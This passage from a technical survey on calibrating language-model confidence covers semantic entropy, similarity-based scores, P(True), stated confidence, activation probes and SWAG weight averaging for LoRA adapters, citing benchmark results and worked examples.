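If the answer starts with "Paris", g is close to 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.64. If it starts with "Rome", g is close to 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it starts with an uninformative token such as "The", g stays at 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. The rescaling cancels this multiplier, so the token's probability stays the same.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. A model that already tracks which answer it is likely to reach could therefore make the adjustment with little extra computation. The claim that training would produce such a circuit remains a conjecture.

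If the argument is correct, tests should show that a base model is calibrated on questions where it can predict, before it writes anything, which answers it is likely to give and how often, even if it can't identify the right one. This applies only to confidence in the largest group. Calibrating the probabilities of all groups at once would require too many adjustments for a model to learn, so the theory doesn't imply that the whole distribution used to compute semantic entropy is accurate.

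### What instruction training and reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. The other two, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, contain maths problems, and those in OpenMathInstruct-2 are mostly competition-level.

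For each question, they put five example answers in the prompt and drew 50 answers at a sampling temperature of 1. Depending on the examples, the model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the final answer). They generally grouped maths answers by comparing the final results as text, and factual answers by having another language model judge whether two answers meant the same thing. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

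Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. It made little difference whether they gave a phrase or a sentence, which fits the idea that the model anticipates the meaning before it chooses the wording. Even models with less than a billion parameters did well, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. (A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary enough to reflect how often it is wrong.)

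Many instruct models were overconfident, and reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect this. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to answer A every time. Fifty samples will then all agree, even though the model is right only 60% of the time. This kind of training can therefore make a model repeat the same wrong answer across samples where its answers used to vary, without making it less accurate.

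A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests which stage of training harms calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second was Mistral-7B after further training on example responses, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The third was the second model after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The third model was much worse calibrated than the other two. The direct preference optimization loss doesn't reward accurate probabilities, so the first step of the argument no longer applies. However, this is only one family of models, and Huang and colleagues found that calibration worsened after instruction tuning in several others, so training on example responses may not always be harmless.

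Chain-of-thought reasoning also led to poor calibration on maths, even in base models, but it made them underconfident. If six out of ten chains reach the right answer and the other four each reach a different wrong answer, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. When this happens across a dataset, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is much lower. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems. The theory explains the poor calibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start.

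Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training small LoRA adapters to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of a model's own final answers. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, giving 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The poorly predicted cases were the chain-of-thought ones and the smallest model answering in sentences. Because the cases come from one model family and one dataset, they mostly confirm that reasoning differs from direct answers. They are weaker evidence that calibration gets steadily worse as prediction gets harder.

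The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which collects common human misconceptions. The overconfident and underconfident regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in base models are harder for the theory to explain. Its argument extends to separate groups of questions if the model can easily tell them apart, and a small network could find those regions from the model's activations. If the argument holds, training should have removed much of the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used multiple-choice questions in their tests, so it is unclear whether similar regions exist for written answers.

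### Replacing the entailment model with embeddings

Most versions of semantic entropy depend on an entailment model, which gives little indication of why two answers belong together. It also has to make many comparisons, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair must be checked in both directions. Raveendran and colleagues replace it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They embed each answer together with its question, because "London" alone could answer many questions.

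The algorithm tries several numbers of groups. For each number, it picks one of the sampled answers as the centre of each group and assigns every other answer to the nearest centre. It discards a grouping if the answers in any group are, on average, too far from their centre. Among the remaining groupings, it looks for groups that are compact and far apart, and it stops adding groups once the improvement becomes small. It then calculates the entropy from the weighted group probabilities. A user can inspect the central answers and the distances to see why the score is high.

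Raveendran and colleagues compared the method with six others on 20 pairings of four older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and five question sets. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of them, but its gains over the entailment version were often small. On TriviaQA with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the method scored 0.796 and the entailment version 0.791. With Llama-2-7B, the scores were 0.801 and 0.784. The standard deviations were about 0.02 to 0.03. They also chose two thresholds for each pair of model and dataset by maximizing AUROC on labelled answers, so the method loses one of the main advantages of sampling, which is that it needs no labels.

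The algorithm also makes at least two groups unless the embeddings of all the answers are practically identical. Five answers in one wording and five in another could therefore give an entropy of about 0.69 even if all ten mean the same thing. Short answers limit this problem, because the method removes differences such as capital letters and articles beforehand. The results support embeddings as a workable substitute for entailment, but they don't establish a clear improvement.

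### Deg and EigV: scores without fixed groups

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers belong together, even in doubtful cases. In 2023, Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed scores that keep the degree of similarity. For m answers, let w_ij be the similarity between answers i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be, for example, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. An answer's similarity to itself is 1.

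Deg, short for "degree", is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself:

Deg = 1 − (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j w_ij.

EigV takes its name from eigenvalues. Put the similarities in a matrix W, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of W. The score uses the eigenvalues λ_k of the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) · W · D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix:

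EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k).

If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, L has one zero eigenvalue for each group and its other eigenvalues are 1, so EigV is the number of groups. Deg is then the chance that two answers, picked at random with replacement, have different meanings. The table compares the scores for ten answers.

| Group sizes | Confidence | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
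| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 5 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

When the groups are less clear, the scores can take intermediate values. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have an EigV of 1.33, which is between the values for one group and two, and a Deg of 0.25. Neither score detects repeated errors, because ten identical wrong answers still get the lowest possible value.

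### A comparison of 21 methods

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and, for some methods, DeepSeek-V3. Deg and EigV had the best average rank across seven measures on the four small models, whether the models answered directly or reasoned first.

The table gives the average AUROC over those four models, calculated from the individual results. It leaves out EigV because its averages are within 0.002 of Deg's. "Answer probability" is the probability of the whole generated text. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when prompted to say whether its answer is correct. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's judgement of its own answer.

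| Dataset | Reasoning first? | Deg | Semantic entropy | BSDetector | Answer probability | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | no | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | no | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | yes | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| HumanEval | no | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
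| HumanEval | yes | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

On average, Deg's lead is clearest on TriviaQA, but other methods beat it in some settings. When Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA directly, P(True) scored 0.86 and Deg 0.76. BSDetector did best on GSM8K with reasoning. On HumanEval, most methods performed close to chance, and individual results have a margin of error of about five percentage points because there are so few problems. Programs that do the same thing can look very different, so comparing their text may be a poor way to tell whether they agree. With DeepSeek-V3, Deg scored 0.57 on TriviaQA, 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.41 on HumanEval.

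Semantic entropy scored far below Deg on GSM8K with reasoning, probably because it weights each reasoning chain by its probability. Over 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.05 in log-probability per token makes one chain about 22,000 times as likely as another. A single chain can then take nearly all the weight, which brings the entropy close to zero even if the other chains reach different answers. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. Semantic entropy and Semantic Density, which both use token probabilities, scored 0.73 and 0.75, while simply counting the groups scored 0.86.

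Reasoning before answering made the agreement scores better calibrated. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it cut Deg's ECE from 0.73 to 0.05. Without reasoning, the model gave mostly consistent answers. Judging from the scores, only about 4% of them were right, compared with about 83% after reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning spoils the calibration of base models that are well calibrated when they answer directly, but calibration can still improve in a model that starts out badly overconfident, as this one did.

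The overall ranking deserves some caution. Two of the seven measures always add up to 100%, so they count the same result twice. The methods also don't all seem to have been scored on the same answers. One measure, AUARC, is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more and more of the least certain ones. If Qwen3-4B was right on 4% of the GSM8K questions, even perfectly ranking its answers by certainty would give an AUARC below 20%, but P(True) has an AUARC of 38%. The P(True) prompt probably led to different answers. The comparison between Deg and semantic entropy is more reliable, since both had about the same share of correct answers.

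Ou and colleagues also report that larger models have lower uncertainty scores, and they interpret this as a scaling law under which larger models are better calibrated. However, they tested only two sizes in each family. Lower uncertainty also doesn't imply better calibration, because a model that becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate has lower uncertainty but worse calibration.

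Ou and colleagues' survey lists SWAG, the Laplace approximation for LoRA adapters and several other Bayesian methods, but none of the 21 methods in its experiments samples weights. Each one scores a single answer or compares several answers from the same weights. The success of Deg and EigV is therefore no evidence that sampling answers works better than sampling weights.

### Doubt about the weights

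The paper on training-free Bayesianization, which adds random noise to trained weights, argues that sampling answers from fixed weights doesn't represent uncertainty about the weights themselves. In the yes-or-no example from the first section, two settings of the weights give opposite answers, each with 99% confidence. A user who has only the setting that favours "yes" and draws ten answers has about a 90% chance of getting "yes" every time. Drawing more answers would give a better estimate of that setting's 99% but no information about the other setting.

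The confidence obtained by sampling can still be accurate, even though the objection is right about what sampling measures. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models that answered directly were semantically calibrated with a single setting of the weights. If answers with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time, someone deciding whether to trust an answer can use that number without knowing how much of the doubt comes from the weights. Separating doubt about the weights from other doubt matters more for decisions such as whether to collect more data.

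This reply is much weaker for a model fine-tuned on little data. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models partly to stopping pretraining before the loss on new text starts to rise. Makers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care mainly about accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained past it when fine-tuning on small Winogrande, and their model ended up with a worse NLL than a uniform guess. Such a model clearly has easy improvements left, so the theory gives no reason to expect its samples to be calibrated. Ten answers from it would mostly repeat its overconfidence, and averaging over several plausible settings of the weights could help more.

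## Reading confidence from a single answer

Several methods estimate confidence from a single answer instead of repeated samples. A user can look at the probability the model gave to the answer, ask the model whether the answer is right, or ask for a confidence in words. Someone with access to the activations can also train a probe to predict whether the answer is right. None of these methods changes the language model's weights.

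### The probability of the whole answer

An answer's probability shrinks as the answer gets longer, and the usual correction is to take the nth root for an answer of n tokens. *LUMOS* (2026) defines it for a question q and an answer a as

P_norm(a | q) = exp((1/n) · Σ_i log P(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_(i−1))).

Suppose one answer has 4 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each and another has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each. Their raw probabilities are 0.66 and 0.45, but their length-normalised probabilities are 0.90 and 0.98, so normalising reverses their order.

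Normalising by length can also hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. If a model gives a probability of 100% to 39 tokens in a sentence and 30% to the remaining token, which names a city, the normalised probability is 97%. The raw probability of 30% is the better guide here. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns more generally that normalisation can introduce a new bias.

On maths problems, length is a useful signal because wrong solutions tend to be longer. *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalising the log-likelihood lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood score on three maths datasets. A score based only on solution length, with shorter solutions counted as more confident, was competitive on all three. Raw sequence probability may therefore work well on maths partly because of length, and that advantage would disappear on tasks where long answers are no more likely to be wrong.

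### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")),

where the two probabilities on the right are those of the next token. This takes one short extra run and no labels.

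How well P(True) works depends on the model and task, as Ou and colleagues' comparison showed. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested it on models that answer questions about audio clips. P(True) generally ranked answers better than measures based on sequence probability, but its advantage was less stable on tests of hallucinated sounds and unanswerable questions.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used a similar prompt for code. They asked two models whether the programs each had written were correct, and read the probability of "Yes". For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC was 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.65 on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.72 on LiveCodeBench. It accepted only 45% of its programs, though 80%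 passed the tests. Its "Yes" probabilities were therefore somewhat useful for ranking programs, but a 50% cutoff would have rejected many correct ones.

A model can also output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any service that returns text, and the number can be rescaled like any other confidence.

### Long answers to scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested twelve open instruct and reasoning models on long answers to questions from five multiple-choice and three numerical datasets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. On multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and decided whether it was correct. They used 250 questions per dataset and collected ten answers per prompt, for a total of 685,000 answers. The average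 answer length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets.

They applied four methods to the same stored answers:

| Method | How it works | Typical confidences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a probability that its answer is right | A few values, mostly high |
| P(True) | The model judges its answer true or false | Close to 100% in many models |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies token confidences, after allowing for alternative tokens with the same meaning | Close to zero |
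| Answer consistency | Counts how many of the ten answers agree | Spread out, and higher where accuracy is higher |

Only answer consistency, which needs repeated sampling, was well calibrated. Stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy in instruct models, though it did somewhat better in the gpt-oss reasoning models on hard questions. Claim-conditioned probability was extremely sensitive to answer length because it multiplies the confidences of all the tokens. An answer of 2,403 tokens gets a confidence of only 9%, even if every token has 99.9%.

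Müller and colleagues compare the methods by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure is lenient on answer consistency because it can be high even when the confidences are wrong. Suppose that six of the ten answers to every question are right and the other four are all different wrong answers. The right answers then get a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the correlation is perfect even though the right answers should have had a confidence of 1. A high correlation therefore can't rule out the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in answers given after reasoning. The calibration plots are better evidence, and Müller and colleagues describe them as well aligned across models and datasets.

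A separate experiment helps explain why P(True) failed. Müller and colleagues asked base, instruct and reasoning models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and recorded the probability of each of the four letters. Many instruct models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. P(True) also depends on the probabilities of two answer tokens, so it has the same problem.

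Reasoning models differed by developer. The probabilities of gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral piled up in the same way. Those of Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models stayed spread out, and these models were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, since Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 compare several options in their reasoning while the others settle on one early. The evidence for Magistral is weak because it rarely finished reasoning within the token limit, so the researchers had to cut its reasoning short and add a sentence telling it to answer.

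They also argue that temperature scaling can't repair probabilities that have collapsed in this way. They are right about ranking if the differences between the remaining values are only noise, but the claim is less clearly true of average confidence. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a single temperature fitted on matched data removed most of Mistral-7B's calibration error, so a very overconfident model can still be correctable. However, a low ECE alone wouldn't show that the information had survived, because a model can have a low ECE while giving every answer the same confidence.

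### Stated confidence in frontier models

Larger commercial models often do better than the open models in that benchmark. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

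Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Those five were not necessarily badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, a calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Flash-Lite was clearly miscalibrated.

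GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not all models are overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. *ConfidenceBench* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro joint first, but Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found it overconfident at reading charts, with an average stated confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 84%. On the same charts, GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of 98% and Claude Fable 5 had one of 89%, and both were right 97% of the time. There were only 34 underlying questions, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

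Sánchez also gave models a folder of financial documents and asked questions that required combining facts from several documents. On the hardest questions, with irrelevant documents mixed in, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, yet Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. The test had only 41 questions, and some of the conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

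Results on mathematical proofs are also mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. The ECE was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 was the second most successful model at the task, but its ECE was 0.27. Even the models with lower ECE had large errors in some bins. In the worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.50 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1.

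### Probes on the activations

A probe does require training, although the language model itself stays fixed. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions. For each one, store the activations of one layer at the last token of the question, as a list of numbers h.
2. Mark the model's answers right or wrong.
3. Fit a logistic regression, confidence = sigmoid(w · h + b), which learns one weight for each number in h and a constant b.

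If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Running it adds almost no computation to running the model. The probe gives a confidence before the model starts its answer, so it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, though a probe that reads the activations after the answer can.

A probe can learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, as Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024. This requires no marked answers, but it involves sampling and grouping several answers to each training question.

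In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the activations at each token whether the final answer would be right. A system can then stop a solution that is going wrong. If 30% of the solutions that pass through similar activations succeed, the training loss is lowest when the probe outputs 30%.

In a test of the method on competition maths, Phi-3-mini answered 16% of the problems correctly. When the system withheld the 90% of answers that looked least promising, 64% of the rest were right. Among methods that decided before the answer or at one fixed token, the best reached 34%. Asking the model whether it could answer the question did little better than withholding nothing.

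Probes can be both good at ranking and well calibrated. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe was calibrated on new problems even before temperature scaling. However, the probe missed failures classed as gaps in the model's capability more often than those classed as near misses.

It is less certain how much probes add to signals that take less compute. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two on programs written by code models. For DiffuCoder, which generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, the AUROC was 0.842 with a probe and 0.838 with token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it was 0.677 with a probe and 0.703 with the log-probability of the program.

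*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little information beyond length, token confidence and question difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question. A probe's AUROC may therefore partly reflect which questions are hard, as with semantic entropy.

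### Semantic Self-Distillation

Most probes output one number. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to predict how the language model's sampled answers would be distributed by meaning.

For each of 4,000 training questions, they draw 32 answers at a sampling temperature of 1. They embed each answer and compress the embedding to 16 numbers, z. The small network takes the activations h at the end of the question and outputs a mixture of up to ten Gaussians:

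q(z | h) = Σ_k π_k(h) · N(z; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h)).

Each Gaussian is a cloud of similar meanings, with a centre μ_k, a spread σ_k and a share π_k of the probability. Training makes the 32 sampled answers as probable as possible under this mixture. At the end, the network needs only the question's activations. Its uncertainty score is

H_2 = −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz,

which is low when the probability is concentrated around one meaning and high when it is spread out. An exact formula gives the integral for Gaussians, so no sampling is necessary.

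Phillips and colleagues tested the method on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and open-ended questions from the MMLU exams. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Extra training data | Samples in use? | TriviaQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | none | yes | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of sampled embeddings | none | yes | 0.699 | 0.647 |
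| Correctness probe | marked answers | no | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | sampled answers | no | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | sampled answers | no | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the new method slightly outperformed the sampled spread it was trained to predict. This may be partly because it can assign some uncertainty when all 32 samples repeat the same wrong answer, while the sampled spread is zero in that case. But compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers also made the sampled spread less accurate. With 128 numbers, its AUROC was 0.757, well above the new method's.

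The simpler probes predicted errors better, and the semantic entropy probe doesn't need marked answers either. The main reason to predict a whole distribution is that it can score a particular answer. For most models, these scores distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to an unrelated question with an AUROC above 0.95. They were far worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.62. The scores could therefore be used to detect a document or stored reply that doesn't belong to the question, but not a plausible mistake.

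The method requires sampling during training rather than during use. The 4,000 questions require 128,000 sampled answers. A system that samples ten answers per question would generate that many after 12,800 questions. Phillips and colleagues also recommend using held-out questions to check that the network's scores follow the sampled spread, because for some models the scores hardly did.

### Moving to new subjects and languages

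A probe may learn patterns that hold only in its training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over fairly well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently to other domains, such as from factual questions to maths. Davidov and colleagues also saw good transfer within a domain. Their probe worked almost as well when they trained it on primary-school maths and tested it on competition problems.

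Semantic Self-Distillation lost 0.04 to 0.05 in average AUROC when Phillips and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on MMLU, or the reverse. On MMLU, the three models tested started at only 0.64, so a drop to 0.59 removes more than a third of their advantage over chance (0.5).

Campos and colleagues measured the problem for code by training probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and testing them on programs in another. One probe predicted whether the program was correct, and another predicted whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on it was right. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the model's answer probabilities, which need no labelled examples.

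| Target and model | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Probability, same language | Probability, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Program, gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The probes' scores fell by 0.09 to 0.17, while those of the probabilities hardly changed. The probes still matched or beat the probabilities in every row, but much of their remaining success came from detecting hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method that predicted program correctness scored between 0.58 and 0.64.

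Changing the benchmark hurt verdict prediction more. A probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench verdicts scored 0.48 on BigCodeBench, which is no better than guessing, and the answer probability scored 0.55. When the probe was trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.52 and the answer probability scored 0.67.

Campos and colleagues also restricted the probe to six directions in the activations that control the verdict. They found these directions by copying parts of the activations from one program's run into another's and checking which part transferred the verdict. The restriction raised the verdict AUROC in a new language from 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.65 for gpt-oss-20b. Knowing which activations control a verdict therefore does not reliably help to predict whether the verdict is right.

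## Averaging training snapshots with SWAG

The methods in the last three sections leave the language model's weights unchanged. SWAG trains the model further and uses the differences between weight snapshots saved during that training to estimate how uncertain each weight is.

SWAG builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* as a way to improve predictions on new data with little extra computation. SWA averages the training snapshots into one set of weights. This cancels some of the noise in the individual snapshots, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that it may work as a substitute for lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) at the end of training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*,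 Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) turned SWA into a Bayesian method by fitting a Gaussian around the average.

### From snapshots to a posterior

SWAG has five steps:

1. Start from a trained model and continue training with a learning rate that is high and constant, or that cycles up and down. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate until the weights settle. A high rate keeps them moving between settings that fit the data about equally well.
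2. At regular intervals, usually once per pass over the training data, take a snapshot θ_i. Use it to update a running mean of the weights and a running mean of their squares.
3. Subtract the current running mean from the snapshot and store the result as a deviation D_i. Keep only the last K deviations.
4. Form a Gaussian whose centre is the final mean, θ_SWA, and whose covariance is ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank), where

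 Σ_diag = mean of θ² − θ_SWA² and Σ_low-rank = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_i D_i·D_iᵀ.

5. Draw several settings of the weights from this Gaussian, run the model once with each, and average the probabilities.

Suppose one weight has the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 in four snapshots. Its mean is 1.0 and the mean of its squares is 1.02, so its diagonal variance is 1.02 − 1.0² = 0.02. The running mean after each snapshot is 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives deviations of 0, 0.1, −0.2 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.05, and dividing by K − 1 = 3 gives a low-rank variance of 0.017. Half the sum of the two variances is 0.018, so SWAG draws this weight from a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. SWAG halves the sum because both terms include the weight's variance, and adding them would count it twice.

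The low-rank term also captures how weights vary together. Suppose a second weight has the values 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.0, so that the two weights always add up to 3.0. With only the diagonal term, the two weights would be drawn independently, and their sum would have a variance of 0.04. With the low-rank term, the draws have a correlation of −0.45 and the variance of the sum is 0.02, which is still higher than the zero variance in the snapshots.

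Besides the model itself, SWAG stores K + 2 numbers for each trained weight. For a LoRA adapter with 6 million parameters and K = 10, that is 72 million numbers, compared with 36 trillion for a full covariance matrix.

### How good the approximation is

Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under certain conditions, snapshots from training at a constant learning rate behave like draws from the posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that these conditions don't hold for deep networks, so they checked SWAG's Gaussian directly. They moved an image classifier's weights away from the mean along the directions in which the snapshots varied most, and measured the loss. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG's variance was larger, as it should if the Gaussian has the right shape.

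This check covers only a few directions out of millions. Training stays in a very small part of the space of possible weights, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in randomly chosen directions. The user's choice of learning rate also affects how uncertain the model appears, because larger steps generally scatter the snapshots more widely, which widens the Gaussian.

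The original tests were mostly on images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one classifier with SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. Temperature scaling applied to the SWA weights was often nearly as good as SWAG, but it needed a validation set and did not work well on images from a different collection. Maddox and colleagues also tried SWAG on small recurrent language models. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) from 65.0 with SWA to 64.1, an improvement of only 0.014 nats per token.

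### Why a finished checkpoint is not enough

A finished model has only one value for each weight, so SWAG has no variation to measure. If a downloaded weight is 1.0, the file doesn't show whether 0.8 would have fitted the data equally well. SWAG therefore needs training data, an optimiser and more training steps. When Maddox and colleagues started from downloaded image classifiers, they ran ten more passes over the training data and took four snapshots in each.

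A developer could average checkpoints saved during the original training run. But if the learning rate was already close to zero when they were saved, the checkpoints would be nearly identical and the estimated variance would be far too small.

Unlike temperature scaling, SWAG can change the model's answers, because the centre of the Gaussian is a new set of weights. A team that has tested and approved a model would have to test it again.

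### SWAG on a LoRA adapter

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, made SWAG practical for a language model by applying it only to a LoRA adapter. They used LLaMA-2-7B, now an old model, with rank-8 adapters on its output layer and on two of the matrices in its attention layers. They collected snapshots at half the maximum learning rate of the ordinary fine-tuning and sampled 15 sets of weights for each evaluation.

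They also tested MultiSWAG, which repeats the whole procedure in several independent training runs. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the resulting posterior as an equal mixture of M Gaussians:

q(θ) = (1/M) · Σ_m N(θ; μ_m, Σ_m).

Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). It combines the Gaussians that SWAG fits to several training runs. Each run can end in a different region of good weights, so the mixture covers possibilities that a single Gaussian misses. In the paper's experiments, small ensembles of SWAG models beat ordinary ensembles of the same size at every level of image blur, and large ones did so on heavily blurred images.

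MultiSWAG averages the predictions of the runs rather than their weights. With LoRA, averaging the weights of separate runs could produce a badly wrong update. For example, if A and B are single numbers, one run might end with A = 1 and B = 1, and another with A = −1 and B = −1. Both runs give the same update, B·A = 1, but averaging A and B separately gives an update of zero. This is much less of a problem for SWA because it averages snapshots from a single run, which are close together.

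Onal and colleagues used five runs for MultiSWAG, for MultiSWA (which leaves out the Gaussian sampling) and for an ordinary ensemble. The table gives the test NLL, with accuracy in brackets, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 (77.9%) | 0.69 (76.2%) | 0.68 (78.3%) | 1.14 (57.8%) |
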